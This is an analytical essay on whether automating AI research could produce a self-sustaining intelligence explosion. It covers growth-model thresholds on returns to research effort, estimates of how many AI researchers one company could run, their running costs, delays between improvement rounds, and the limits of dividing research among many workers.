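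Christiano's argument is stronger against the idea that a small project could do it alone. Such a project would be competing with an industry that already had similar AI systems and, he expected, trillions of dollars of accumulated research. That industry would also have found many of the easier improvements. If the money attracted more human researchers, AI systems would also have to match a larger workforce. Doubling the effort in a field of 100,000 people would take ten times as much AI labour as in a field of 10,000.

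Events up to late 2026 fit Christiano's view better than Yudkowsky's. In 2021, Christiano thought Codex, OpenAI's early coding model, was not yet useful, and he expected gradually better coding assistants to greatly speed up programming. AI now speeds up research at Anthropic, though apparently not enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. But Yudkowsky never denied that weaker systems would come first, so their arrival doesn't rule out a threshold ahead.

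Christiano also described how a sudden jump could still happen. If people refused to use AI for AI research, or were unable to, while its abilities kept improving, and then started using it, he thought a very rapid takeoff was likely. The first AI systems put to work as researchers would then be far better than those in his gradual scenario, so a company might need far fewer of them.

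## How large must the AI workforce be for progress to sustain its own acceleration?

In the small-base argument, progress takes off once AI systems do about as much research as the human staff. In the growth model that economists usually apply to AI research, AI systems must instead supply more than a certain share of all research labour, and that share depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If that happens too quickly, no workforce is large enough to sustain the acceleration.

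### The growth model

The economist Charles Jones published the original model in 1995 to explain technological progress in whole economies. In the version that Chan and colleagues use, software quality, A, improves over time at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

where E is effective research labour, human and AI work added together after adjusting for quality and speed. The exponent λ measures how strongly the pace responds to more researchers working at the same time. The exponent β measures how much harder each improvement is to find than the one before.

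Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate of software quality, which is E^λ / A^β. If λ is 0.5, doubling the growth rate takes four times as many researchers. If β is 1, every doubling of software quality halves the growth rate that a fixed workforce can achieve, so a company's software progress would slow down if it never hired anybody or bought any chips.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, so E = kA, where k is the number of researcher-equivalents that a company gets from each unit of software quality. A company that puts more chips to work on research has a higher k. Substituting kA for E turns the growth rate into

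k^λ × A^(λ−β)

The number of copies enters through k, which multiplies the growth rate by the same factor at every level of software quality. Whether the growth rate rises or falls as software improves depends only on the exponent λ − β. Progress accelerates if and only if λ is larger than β.

Researchers usually express this condition with the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research effort. This ratio is the number of times software quality doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research effort. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a constant percentage rate if r is 1, and slows if r is below 1.

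A large enough AI workforce can make progress very fast without making it self-sustaining. Suppose two companies have equally good software, but one runs ten times as many AI researchers as the other. If λ is 0.5, the larger company progresses about 3.2 times as fast. But progress at both companies slows down if r is 0.7 and speeds up if r is 1.4.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches the same conclusion with a different model. The model compares how much an improvement raises research productivity in the next round with how much harder that round has become. In its basic version, more staff, money or compute speeds up both effects equally, so the balance between them doesn't change. Burtsev also includes the share of AI-generated improvements that survive testing and end up in the next system. A company that still used human reviewers could therefore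 have a stronger feedback loop than an autonomous AI workforce whose results mostly fail evaluation.

Software can also improve a great deal within a year even if progress is slowing. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives an example in which software quality doubles in the first month after full automation and r is only 0.7. Each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last: 30 days, then 41, 55, 74 and 100. Software still becomes about 30 times better in under a year. With more AI researchers, progress would be faster still, because k determines how long the first doubling takes.

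The assumption that labour grows in proportion to software quality, E = kA, is safest when better software means AI that needs less compute to run. When the improvement produces a more capable model instead, Chan and colleagues have to assume that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to training efficiency, which they call potentially questionable. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, suggests in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that a mathematical model based on efficiency describes a "labour explosion" more than an intelligence explosion. He treats it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

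### People and AI systems together

Companies will probably keep employing human researchers for some time after AI systems start to do much of the work. The calculation below uses a simple extension of the model to cover this case. It is an illustration, not a published estimate.

Let H be the number of human researchers and N the number of researcher-equivalents that AI systems supply, so that E = H + N. Assume that N grows in proportion to software quality while H and the stock of chips stay fixed. When software improves by 1 per cent, N also rises by 1 per cent, but total labour rises by only N/(H + N) per cent because the number of humans hasn't changed. The extra labour raises the growth rate by λ × N/(H + N) per cent, and the greater difficulty of finding ideas lowers it by β per cent. Progress accelerates if the first effect is larger:

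N/(H + N) > 1/r

For r above 1, this is the same as N > H/(r − 1). If r is 1 or below, no number of AI researchers satisfies the condition.

| Returns to research effort (r) | Share of research labour AI must exceed | Researcher-equivalents needed alongside 1,000 humans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 or below | impossible | no number is enough |
| 1.07 | 93% | about 14,000 |
| 1.2 | 83% | 5,000 |
| 1.39 | 72% | about 2,600 |
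| 1.9 | 53% | about 1,100 |
| 2 | 50% | 1,000 |
| 3.21 | 31% | about 450 |

Matching the human staff is therefore enough only if r is above 2, which is higher than most estimates. At lower values, the new AI labour gives progress a one-off boost, and the growth rate then starts to fall again.

The threshold rises in proportion to the human workforce. If all of Anthropic's roughly 3,000 technical employees counted as researchers, the company would need about 7,700 researcher-equivalents at an r of 1.39. If only 50 exceptional people drove progress, about 130 would be enough, but each would have to contribute as much as one of those 50.

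The size of the AI workforce matters more here than under full automation, because a company can raise AI's share of the labour by running more copies. An AI workforce that starts below the threshold can still reach it later. As long as r is above 1, N keeps growing as software improves and eventually passes H/(r − 1). This could take a long time, but starting with more AI labour can shorten the wait by years. Suppose that software quality is doubling every 4.5 months, with λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and 1,000 human researchers. If AI starts at 100 researcher-equivalents, software has to become 26 times better before progress stops slowing down. That takes nearly six years without new staff or chips, and by then the growth rate has fallen to about a fifth of its original level. If AI starts at 1,000, the turning point comes after about seven months, and the growth rate falls by only 13 per cent.

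This whole calculation assumes that AI work can fully replace human work. With H + N, a company short of people can always make up for it with more AI. Suppose instead that people and AI systems do different parts of the research, and that a 1 per cent increase in AI labour always raises the total by 0.6 per cent (E = H^0.4 × N^0.6). At an r of 1.39, progress accelerates only if the total rises by more than 0.72 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in AI labour. Even a million AI researchers would not be enough, and the company would have to automate more of the work instead of running more copies.

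The calculation also assumes that r stays constant, that compute for experiments never runs short, and that any number of researchers can work in parallel. The last two assumptions become less plausible as the workforce grows.

It is also unclear whose researchers H should include. Companies learn from one another and from universities, so much of the human effort behind a company's progress happens elsewhere. If H covers the whole field, the threshold is far higher than it would be for one company's staff, but AI systems at other companies also count towards it. In Burtsev's model, two companies could sustain an acceleration together even if neither could alone. Suppose that each improvement at one company leads to 0.7 of a further improvement there and another 0.4 at its rival. Each improvement then leads to 1.1 more across the two companies.

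### How large is r?

Researchers estimate r by comparing the growth of software quality with the growth of research effort. If software quality doubled six times while research effort doubled four times, r would be about 1.5. Both quantities are hard to measure.

The best-known estimates come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), which covers computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Ho and Whitfill used published estimates of how quickly the computing power or data needed to reach a given performance has fallen to measure software quality. They counted papers in each field as a stand-in for research effort.

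Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, and the highest is for language models. The 90 per cent interval for language models runs from 1.07 to 3.21. For a company with 1,000 human researchers, these bounds give thresholds of about 14,000 and 450 researcher-equivalents. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values of 1 or below, at which no AI workforce would be large enough. Because the formula for the threshold divides by r − 1, a small error in r changes the threshold greatly when r is close to 1.

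Eth and Davidson's report relies on similar estimates by Epoch AI for a wider range of software:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
| --- | --- |
| Computer vision | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, efficiency in using data | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Programs that solve logic problems (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 |
| Linear programming (a kind of mathematical optimisation) | 1.1 |

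Eth and Davidson give the most weight to computer vision because it resembles frontier AI more closely than the other fields in the table do. They conclude that r is probably above 1. The evidence leans that way, but we can infer little about language models from an estimate of 3.5 for logic solvers, and the estimate for chess, where progress is unusually well recorded, is below 1.

Counting papers is a crude way to measure research. Frontier companies publish only part of their work, and many papers contribute nothing to the models those companies release. A count of language papers also misses ideas from other fields, such as the transformer's residual connections, which came largely from computer vision. Counting papers from more fields would include that work, but also a lot of irrelevant research. Leaving out some of the effort biases the estimate of r only if that effort grew at a different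 rate from the effort counted, and the bias could be in either direction.

Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second measure based on OpenAI's staff and compute between 2022 and 2025. Staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, compute about 3.7-fold and software efficiency about threefold. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research input, as they estimate from spending, these figures imply an r of about 0.96, just below the threshold. They say that correcting for scarce experiment compute would divide all their estimates by three. However, this measure omits the academic research on which OpenAI draws. If academic effort grew more slowly than OpenAI's, the true r would be higher.

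Other biases make estimates of r too high or too low. Like Shulman, Chan and colleagues worry that some apparent software progress depended on more chips, since some methods, including the transformer, give much larger gains at large scale. If so, the estimates are too high. But most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better ways of using tools, which biases them downward. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* similarly argues that some earlier analyses underestimated r by assuming software progress that was too slow, but also ignored innovations that work only with more compute, which has the opposite effect.

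Even a perfect historical estimate might not apply to an AI workforce. Economists have mostly tested the model on economies growing by a few per cent a year, while an intelligence explosion could multiply research labour many times over in a few years. And r will eventually fall because computation has physical limits. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* makes r decline as software approaches the best that is possible. A company might therefore need more and more AI labour to keep progress accelerating, and eventually no amount would be enough.

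### A path to tenfold speed

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates to show how quickly progress could accelerate after full automation. They average the figures for the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and therefore an r of about 1.39.

With these values, each doubling of software quality raises the growth rate by 31 per cent, so the next doubling takes 76 per cent as long. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, in line with recent estimates of how fast training efficiency improves, the second takes 3.4 months, the third 2.6 and the fourth 2.0. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting level after about 8.5 doublings, or roughly 17 months. At that speed, a year's worth of progress at the original pace takes about five weeks.

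Chan and colleagues start the path at the pace of human-led research, with no initial jump from a larger workforce. If AI systems supplied twice as much labour at the start, every doubling would be faster, but each would still take 76 per cent as long as the one before.

The value of λ is more doubtful than the value of r. A λ of 1.40 means that twice as many researchers working in parallel make progress 2.6 times as fast. But duplicated work and time spent coordinating should make λ less than 1, which is why Ord's statement of the model sets 1 as the upper limit. λ could exceed 1 if the help researchers give one another outweighed the duplication, but experience of large organisations suggests that this can't be assumed.

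This is probably because the data can't separate λ (how much extra researchers help) from β (how quickly ideas get harder to find). Ho and Whitfill have only an average rate of software progress for each field, and the same average could result if both effects are strong or if both are weaker. They call exponents above 1 unrealistic and hope that the ratio between λ and β is more reliable than either value alone.

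Knowing r is enough to tell whether progress accelerates, but not how fast. Suppose that r is still 1.39 but λ is 0.5, which makes β about 0.36. Each doubling of software quality now takes 91 per cent as long as the last. Progress takes about 44 months to become ten times faster, instead of 17, and software quality must double 24 times instead of 8.5. That is a 16-million-fold improvement instead of a 360-fold one, and software might well reach its limits first. Duplicated work could therefore turn an intelligence explosion into a much more gradual acceleration, even with r well above 1.

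### How strong was the loop in 2026?

An r above 1 would mean that progress could sustain its own acceleration once AI systems did enough of the research. Whether they already do enough is a separate matter. Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop as it stood in 2026, with people still doing much of the work. They multiply three responses together:

- **Software to research effort.** They set this at 1, because software efficiency, research staff and experiment compute had all been growing about threefold a year.
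- **Research effort to AI capability.** This is how much more research a company can do when its models improve, and almost nobody has measured it.
- **AI capability to software.** They estimate this at about 6.5 on the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. On this scale, a doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

The acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. Since the first factor is 1 and the third is 6.5, the second must be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means each additional point on the index must raise research productivity by about 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15 per cent more productive.

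Cunningham and colleagues compare this with experience since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet alongside its coding agent and there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic engineers surveyed in 2026 reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. Reaching 15 per cent a point would have required roughly a tenfold gain.

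The 9 per cent figure is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gains. Research also needs compute, so a given percentage increase in engineering speed raises research output by a smaller percentage. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. If those smaller gains applied to AI research, each point would be worth only 2 to 4 per cent, and the loop would be about 3.5 to 7 times too weak.

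But an average over more than a year can hide a recent increase. Early models gave researchers little help, and the latest improvements may have added much more than 9 per cent a point. For this reason Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. The starting share may have been tiny, but a change like this could quickly make an average out of date.

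Their framework can also be used to estimate how large the AI workforce would have to be in terms of spending. The missing response is roughly the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers, multiplied by the percentage increase in copies that would be worth as much as one point of capability. A 2023 Epoch AI study implies that this increase is about 15 to 30 per cent. At 30 per cent, a company would pass the threshold once AI labour accounted for about half of its research spending. At 15 per cent, the required share would be slightly over 100 per cent, so the company could not reach the threshold. These figures are only a rough guide because the study covers much older models, but they again suggest that AI's share of the research is the most important quantity to track.

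This calculation allows for acceleration even though it sets the returns to research, r, at 1, a value at which no number of AI researchers is enough under the earlier formula. The earlier formula assumes that doubling software quality doubles the AI workforce. If better software also makes each AI researcher much more capable, one doubling could multiply the effective workforce by up to about four on the 2023 figures, and AI systems would need to supply a smaller share of the labour. The value of a more capable AI researcher relative to additional copies therefore matters about as much as r.

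### Delays between rounds

In the growth model, a software improvement immediately enlarges the AI workforce. In practice, a company has to test the improvement, often train a new model with it, and deploy that model. Ord calls the time one such cycle takes the generation time, and shows that it changes what kinds of explosion are possible.

On Chan and colleagues' path to tenfold speed, software quality doubles in about two weeks by the ninth doubling, although training a frontier model can take three months or more. The underlying equation reaches infinite software quality after about 19 months. If the company instead upgrades its AI researchers only once every three months, with everything else unchanged, software becomes 360 times better after a little over 24 months, compared with 17 in the original calculation. With upgrades every six months, it takes about 31 months. Progress still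 accelerates in both cases, but software quality never becomes infinite.

Ord proves that if every round takes at least some minimum time, software quality can't reach infinity in finite time, because a company can complete only finitely many rounds before any given date and each adds only a finite amount. Growth can still be faster than exponential, with the percentage growth rate rising indefinitely. Quality can reach infinity in finite time only if the rounds shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite period.

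The size of the improvement in each round matters little to this result. In one of Ord's examples, the rounds shorten too slowly (the nth takes 1/n units of time), and progress never reaches infinity in finite time, even though each round brings an astronomically large improvement. In another, the rounds shorten very slightly faster, and progress reaches infinity in finite time even though the improvements keep getting smaller. Ord concludes that an explosion in the strict sense is much harder to achieve than the usual equations imply, but that faster-than-exponential growth is still quite possible.

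An intelligence explosion in the looser sense depends on how far a larger workforce can shorten the rounds. More AI researchers can get more done in each round, and they may find quicker ways to train models. But a training run that has already started takes just as long with a million AI researchers as with a thousand. Burtsev finds a corresponding limit. If each improvement leads to 1.5 further improvements in the next round, and a round takes six months, a small lead can grow by at most about 50 per cent every six months, however much research the company does in the meantime.

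Rounds of improvement vary in length. Ord notes that AI systems can redesign the software around a model in seconds, while a better method of initial training takes months to produce results and a new generation of chip-making equipment can take decades. The fastest rounds improve only a small part of the system, so they would probably run out of useful changes quickly unless the slower ones kept improving the rest.

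Ord considers it plausible that an explosion would pass through several phases. Progress would start at the steady pace of human research, then speed up as AI systems shortened the rounds. Once the rounds could get no shorter, progress would settle into steady exponential growth at a much higher rate, then level off as AI approached some limit on its abilities. The acceleration would be temporary, but it could still compress years of progress into months, depending on how short the rounds become.

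Ord suggests that governments might require frontier companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and for later training on problems with checkable answers. Growth rates alone would be a poor guide. If capability grew by 10, 20 and then 30 per cent in three successive months, this would count as growth heading for infinity in many economists' models, but the same figures also fit a process that never reaches infinity. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord said that AI improving itself probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he still finds one credible.

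## How many AI researchers could one company run?

A company with a human staff the size of Anthropic's might need some thousands of researcher-equivalents for self-sustaining acceleration. Chan and colleagues estimate that one company's chips could run about 20 million, if the company had a model that was good enough to do the research and needed no more computing power to run than today's models. If the model needed much more computing power, the number could fall to 2,000.

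### Counting in tokens

The method of dividing a day's tokens by the tokens in a workday comes from Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, October 2025). They estimated OpenAI's daily tokens in two ways. The first started from its computing power, which was equal to about 1.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. About 44 per cent of that went to running models, enough for about 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could produce between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day. The second started from ChatGPT's traffic of about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens a message, plus a quarter more for businesses using the model in their own software, this came to 20 trillion tokens. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion.

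Chan and colleagues use a round 10 trillion. For the length of a workday, they turn to a benchmark of AI research tasks on which models produced about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours. The division is

10¹³ tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷

or 20 million researchers. They allow for a tenfold error either way in the tokens per researcher-day, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million.

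Epoch AI's own estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that AI could already do in 2025, so it does not imply that OpenAI could replace 7 million people. Chan and colleagues instead ask how many researchers existing chips could run if a model reached expert level.

### How many tokens make a day's research?

The 500,000-token figure is how much the models wrote in a run, which may differ from how much they would need to write to match an expert's day of work. Forethought's 2025 report by Eth and Davidson notes that AI systems could beat human experts on some AI research tasks when both had two hours, but that people did better with more time. If a model does five hours' worth of expert work in an eight-hour run, 500,000 tokens produce five hours of research, and if it can't do the task at all, no number of tokens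 is enough.

Epoch AI tried two other conversions. The first uses the speed of human thought, roughly 380 words a minute or 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would make OpenAI's tokens equivalent to 80 million workers. The second uses METR's software tasks, on which GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens to do what takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million tokens for eight hours of work. At that rate, Chan and colleagues' 10 trillion tokens a day would equal 1.3 to 12.5 million researchers, a range entirely below their central estimate.

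Even the lower conversion may be too generous, because it treats a day of research as eight separate one-hour jobs. An agent on a long project has to keep track of what it has already tried. Long texts also make chips less efficient, because the chips spend more of their time fetching data from memory.

An older approach divides a company's computing power by that of a human brain instead of counting tokens. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, OpenAI's chips could run the equivalent of only about 100,000 brains. Nobody knows the brain's true figure to within a factor of ten, and knowing it wouldn't tell us how efficient AI software is. Still, two reasonable-sounding methods give answers about 70 times apart, so none of these numbers deserves much trust beyond its order of magnitude.

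### Who else needs the chips?

The estimate of 20 million AI researchers assumes that they use all of OpenAI's inference compute, most of which presumably serves customers. OpenAI would have to shut down ChatGPT to free up that much. A tenth of the compute would run 2 million AI researchers. OpenAI could instead take chips from experiments, but the AI researchers would then be less able to test their ideas.

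In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected that at the end of 2027, with AI doing the research, the leading company would use 35 per cent of its compute for experiments, 20 per cent for generating training data, and only about 6 per cent for running the AI researchers themselves. These shares are guesses made for a scenario, but they suggest that a company would not fill its data centres with as many AI researchers as would fit.

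However, the token figure is probably too low by now, because it dates from 2025 and OpenAI's spending on compute has since been growing about threefold a year. Even 2 million is more than 400 times OpenAI's entire staff in March 2026, so competition from customers for compute can't make the AI workforce small unless the model is also expensive to run.

### Estimates made in other ways

Eth and Davidson note that training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so a company that has finished a training run can use the same chips to run many copies. In 2025 they estimated that a company could probably run hundreds of thousands, each producing about ten words a second, and expected the number to reach many millions within a few years. A copy working at that speed around the clock generates about 1.1 million tokens a day, or a little over two researcher-days at 500,000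 tokens each.

In Forethought's later paper on the speed of a software explosion, Davidson and Houlden define full automation as the point at which a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. In their example, the company has 30,000 such systems. They assume this number rather than estimate it, so it isn't evidence of how many systems a company could run or would need.

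The highest well-known estimate is from Situational Awareness (2024), in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, projected that a leading company could run the equivalent of 100 million researchers by 2027. He assumed the company would have tens of millions of A100s (the Nvidia chip before the H100) at $1 an hour each, and used the price of GPT-4 Turbo to convert dollars into tokens, which gave about a trillion tokens an hour. He took human thought to be 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, so this was equivalent to about 200 million people working day and night. Reserving half the chips for experiments left 100 million.

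Aschenbrenner's projection of token supply has held up well. He expected a trillion tokens an hour, or 24 trillion a day, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was already generating 19 trillion a day in autumn 2025. He also expected the price per token of the best models to stay roughly flat, and GPT-5's list price was about a third of GPT-4 Turbo's. His conversion from tokens to labor has held up much worse, since GPT-5 needed 100,000 to a million tokens for an hour of human work, 17 to 170 times his figure. At 500,000 tokens per researcher-day, his 12 trillion tokens a day for research would support 24 million researchers.

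AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, has hundreds of thousands of AI research assistants working inside a company by 2027. Dean's supporting forecast has about a million copies by the end of that year, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. On the same conversion, they would do the work of more than 100 million researchers. They would run on 6 per cent of the company's compute, which equals about a million H100s, nearly as much as OpenAI had for all purposes in 2025. Dean warns that this part of the forecast depends heavily on the scenario's assumption of very rapid progress.

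| Estimate | AI workforce | Chips it would use | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chan and colleagues | 20 million researchers (2 to 200 million) | all of OpenAI's inference chips | existing chips, future expert-level model |
| Epoch AI | 7 million workers (400,000 to 300 million) | all of OpenAI's inference chips | 2025, on tasks AI could already do |
| Eth and Davidson | hundreds of thousands of copies, later many millions | the chips that trained the model | 2025, then within a few years |
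| Davidson and Houlden | 30 copies per human researcher, at 30 times human speed | not specified | full automation, by definition |
| Situational Awareness | 100 million researchers | half of tens of millions of A100s | 2027 |
| Dean | 1 million copies at 50 times human speed | 6% of the leading company's compute | end of 2027 |

Most of these figures are in the millions or above, but they aren't independent. Davidson worked on three of the six, and most of the others rest on similar guesses about how many tokens equal a person's thought. All but Epoch AI's are for systems that can do the whole job, and depend on those systems being cheap enough to run in bulk.

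### What if the first capable system is expensive?

Eth and Davidson describe how that assumption could fail. Reasoning models do better when they think for longer, so the first system to match experts at everything may do it by thinking for a very long time. If it needed thousands of seconds to produce what an expert produces in one, 10 million copies would do only as much work as a few thousand people.

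The same adjustment to Chan and colleagues' estimate looks like this:

| Running cost compared with today's models | Researchers on all inference compute | Researchers on a tenth of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| the same | 20 million | 2 million |
| 10 times | 2 million | 200,000 |
| 100 times | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| 1,000 times | 20,000 | 2,000 |

With 3,000 human researchers and an r of 1.39, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration was about 7,700 researcher-equivalents. At 1,000 times today's cost, a company would pass that threshold if it used all its inference compute, but not if it used only a tenth of it.

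A company short of good researchers might well buy such an expensive system rather than wait for the price to fall. At GPT-5's price of $10 per million tokens, 500,000 tokens cost $5. A thousand times that is $5,000 a day, or about $1.25 million for a working year. Anthropic's average employee cost at least that much in the first half of 2026, counting stock-based pay. If a company can buy more ability by letting a model think for longer, the first AI researchers it uses are likely to be expensive, and therefore few.

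Toby Ord found some evidence for this pattern in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, where he used a METR chart of performance against spending to work out what AI agents cost per hour of human work replaced. At their most economical, they ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3, while a human software engineer cost $120. But costs rose steeply as a model approached the limit of its ability. GPT-5 cost $13 an hour on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. On the longest tasks it could manage, o3 cost $350 an hour and failed half of them. Ord concludes that new abilities may first appear at an impractical price, so companies would have to wait for the price to come down.

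Ord's data are limited, as he had curves for only a handful of models, and METR had estimated some of OpenAI's prices, which may have been several times too high. *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting...*, a reply on LessWrong, reaches the opposite conclusion. It compares the cost of AI with the cost of human labour at the length of task that each model completes half the time, and finds that AI's relative cost has not increased from one frontier model to the next. Capping the AI's budget at 1/32 of the human cost barely slows progress, and the length of task still doubles about every three months.

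Both could be right, because a given model gets very expensive near its limit, while its successor may do the same task for little money. If so, the first system will probably be expensive, but it won't stay that way for long. The thousandfold case is also more expensive than anything in Ord's data, at $5,000 per eight-hour day, or $625 an hour. However, all this evidence comes from tasks with a clear endpoint. Choosing a research direction could take far more computing, or something that extra computing can't provide.

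### More researchers on the same chips

A company can run more AI researchers on the chips it already has by training a small model to imitate a large one, storing the model's numbers less precisely, sending easy steps to a model that uses less compute, or saving earlier calculations so that an agent doesn't redo them each time it rereads a document.

Estimates of how fast this happens vary widely. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), puts the gain from better algorithms at about threefold a year, based on models that anyone can download. Including better chips raises the gain to at least fourfold. Prices have fallen faster, by five- to 13-fold a year in the studies the report cites. A study cited by Chan and colleagues found yearly drops of nine- to 900-fold, depending on the level of performance. But prices also fall because of better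 hardware and more intense competition, neither of which lets a fixed set of chips run more researchers.

Suppose that a company starts with the 2,000 expensive researchers in the last row of the table above, and that running costs keep falling at a steady rate:

| Yearly fall in running cost | Time to reach 20,000 | Time to reach 2 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold (algorithms only) | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
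| 4-fold (halving every six months) | 1.7 years | 5 years |
| 9-fold (slowest price fall) | 1 year | 3.1 years |
| 900-fold (fastest price fall) | 4 months | 1 year |

At threefold growth a year, the company would pass the threshold of 7,700 after about 15 months. So in this model, AI systems that are expensive to run at first delay the acceleration but don't prevent it. The delay could still matter a great deal to a government or a rival company, because the first AI system able to do the research would arrive before the company could run a large workforce of them.

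The AI researchers would also help cut their own running costs. Eth and Davidson guess that full automation could shorten the doubling time for efficiency from about six months to one or two months. A thousandfold fall in cost, which is ten doublings, would then take 10 to 20 months. But they assume a workforce that already does far more research than people do. Two thousand AI researchers alongside 3,000 human ones would speed up progress much less, at least at first.

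A company may also prefer to use its efficiency gains for a better model instead of more copies. Genewein and colleagues note that more advanced systems might need much more compute, which would offset the falling cost of running older ones. A company could then have huge numbers of AI researchers running on last year's model and only a few thousand running on the best one. Davidson and Houlden's example divides the gains between more copies and better ones. After software improvements equivalent to a million-fold increase in computing power, their 30,000 AI researchers become 30 million, each thinking four times as fast, which gives 4,000 times as much labour. The rest of the gain goes into making each researcher more capable.

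### Needed, or just available?

Scenarios with millions of AI researchers mostly describe how many a company could run, rather than how many an intelligence explosion would need. A company that can run 20 million on its existing chips will probably run a lot of them, even if 7,700 would be enough. So if an intelligence explosion happened with 20 million AI researchers, we couldn't infer that it had needed that many.

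Full automation doesn't imply any particular number either. Davidson and Houlden note that it could mean replacing each researcher with one slightly better AI system or with a million much better ones.

Millions of AI researchers might be necessary for one purpose, making research much faster straight away. In Davidson and Houlden's model, with their median values, doubling the number of researchers working in parallel makes software progress only 23 per cent faster. For a company with 3,000 human researchers, adding 2,000 AI researchers of equal speed and quality would make progress about 17 per cent faster, and adding 20,000 would not quite double it. Adding 2 million would make it seven times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would take about 6.5 million, more than a company could run on a tenth of its inference compute, even if each needed only as much compute as it would today.

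That last number depends very strongly on how well research divides among many workers. Across the range that Davidson and Houlden consider, a tenfold speed-up would take anywhere from about 140,000 AI researchers, if research divides well, to 14 billion, if it divides badly.

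## Can a larger number of AI researchers replace better or faster ones?

If research is hard to divide among many workers, even millions of AI researchers may not make progress ten times as fast. But a company can also run copies that think faster or do better research, and many people who model an intelligence explosion expect a gain in speed or ability to help more than the same gain in number.

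### Why a hundred times the staff gives less than a hundred times the progress

If the returns to scale of research labour (λ) are 0.5, a workforce 100 times as large makes progress only 10 times as fast, because 100 to the power of 0.5 is 10. The average researcher then contributes a tenth as much as before.

Part of the loss comes from duplicated work. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, compares research with manufacturing. A factory owner who doubles the workers, machines and land can at least double output by doing the same thing twice. A second research team that repeats the first team's work produces another copy of its paper, which is worth almost nothing.

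Some steps also have to wait for others. A researcher can't interpret an experiment before it has run, or fix a flaw in a method that nobody has invented yet. The larger the group, the more time its members spend dividing up the work, reading one another's results and combining them.

*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) gives a formula for the effect of waiting and coordination on a team of AI agents, adapted from a rule about computer programs that run on many processors:

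speed-up = 1 / ((1 − F) + F / (N × E))

If agents can do 80 per cent of a code review side by side, and coordination takes up 20 per cent of their effort, two agents are 1.4 times as fast as one, eight are 3.1 times as fast, and no number of agents can be more than five times as fast. If coordination takes up enough of their effort, a team is slower than a single agent. Similarly, a research project in which just 1 per cent of the work had to happen in sequence could never go more than 100 times as fast, even with 20 million researchers.

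The exponent λ implies no such maximum. If λ is 0.5, every doubling of the workforce raises the pace by 41 per cent, however large the workforce already is.

| λ | Pace with 100 times as many researchers | Researchers needed for 10 times the pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 4 times | 2,200 times as many |
| 0.4 | 6 times | 320 times as many |
| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times as many |
| 0.7 | 25 times | 27 times as many |
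| 1 | 100 times | 10 times as many |

Modellers have mostly used values between 0.3 and 0.7, based on economics, studies of software engineering or guesswork. Forethought's paper on the speed of a software explosion uses a median of about 0.3, and one commenter could find no justification for that figure. Chan and colleagues use 1.40, which is far above the usual range. Their value comes from estimates by Ho and Whitfill, who warn in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that scaling up the number of researchers in the growth model can overstate progress, because real research can be split among only so many people.

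When λ is below 1, the first AI researchers added speed up research the most. At λ = 0.5, adding 3,000 of them to a human staff of 3,000 raises the pace by 41 per cent. Raising it a further 41 per cent takes another 6,000, and the same increase again takes another 12,000. This supports the view that a modest AI workforce could matter.

### Faster copies

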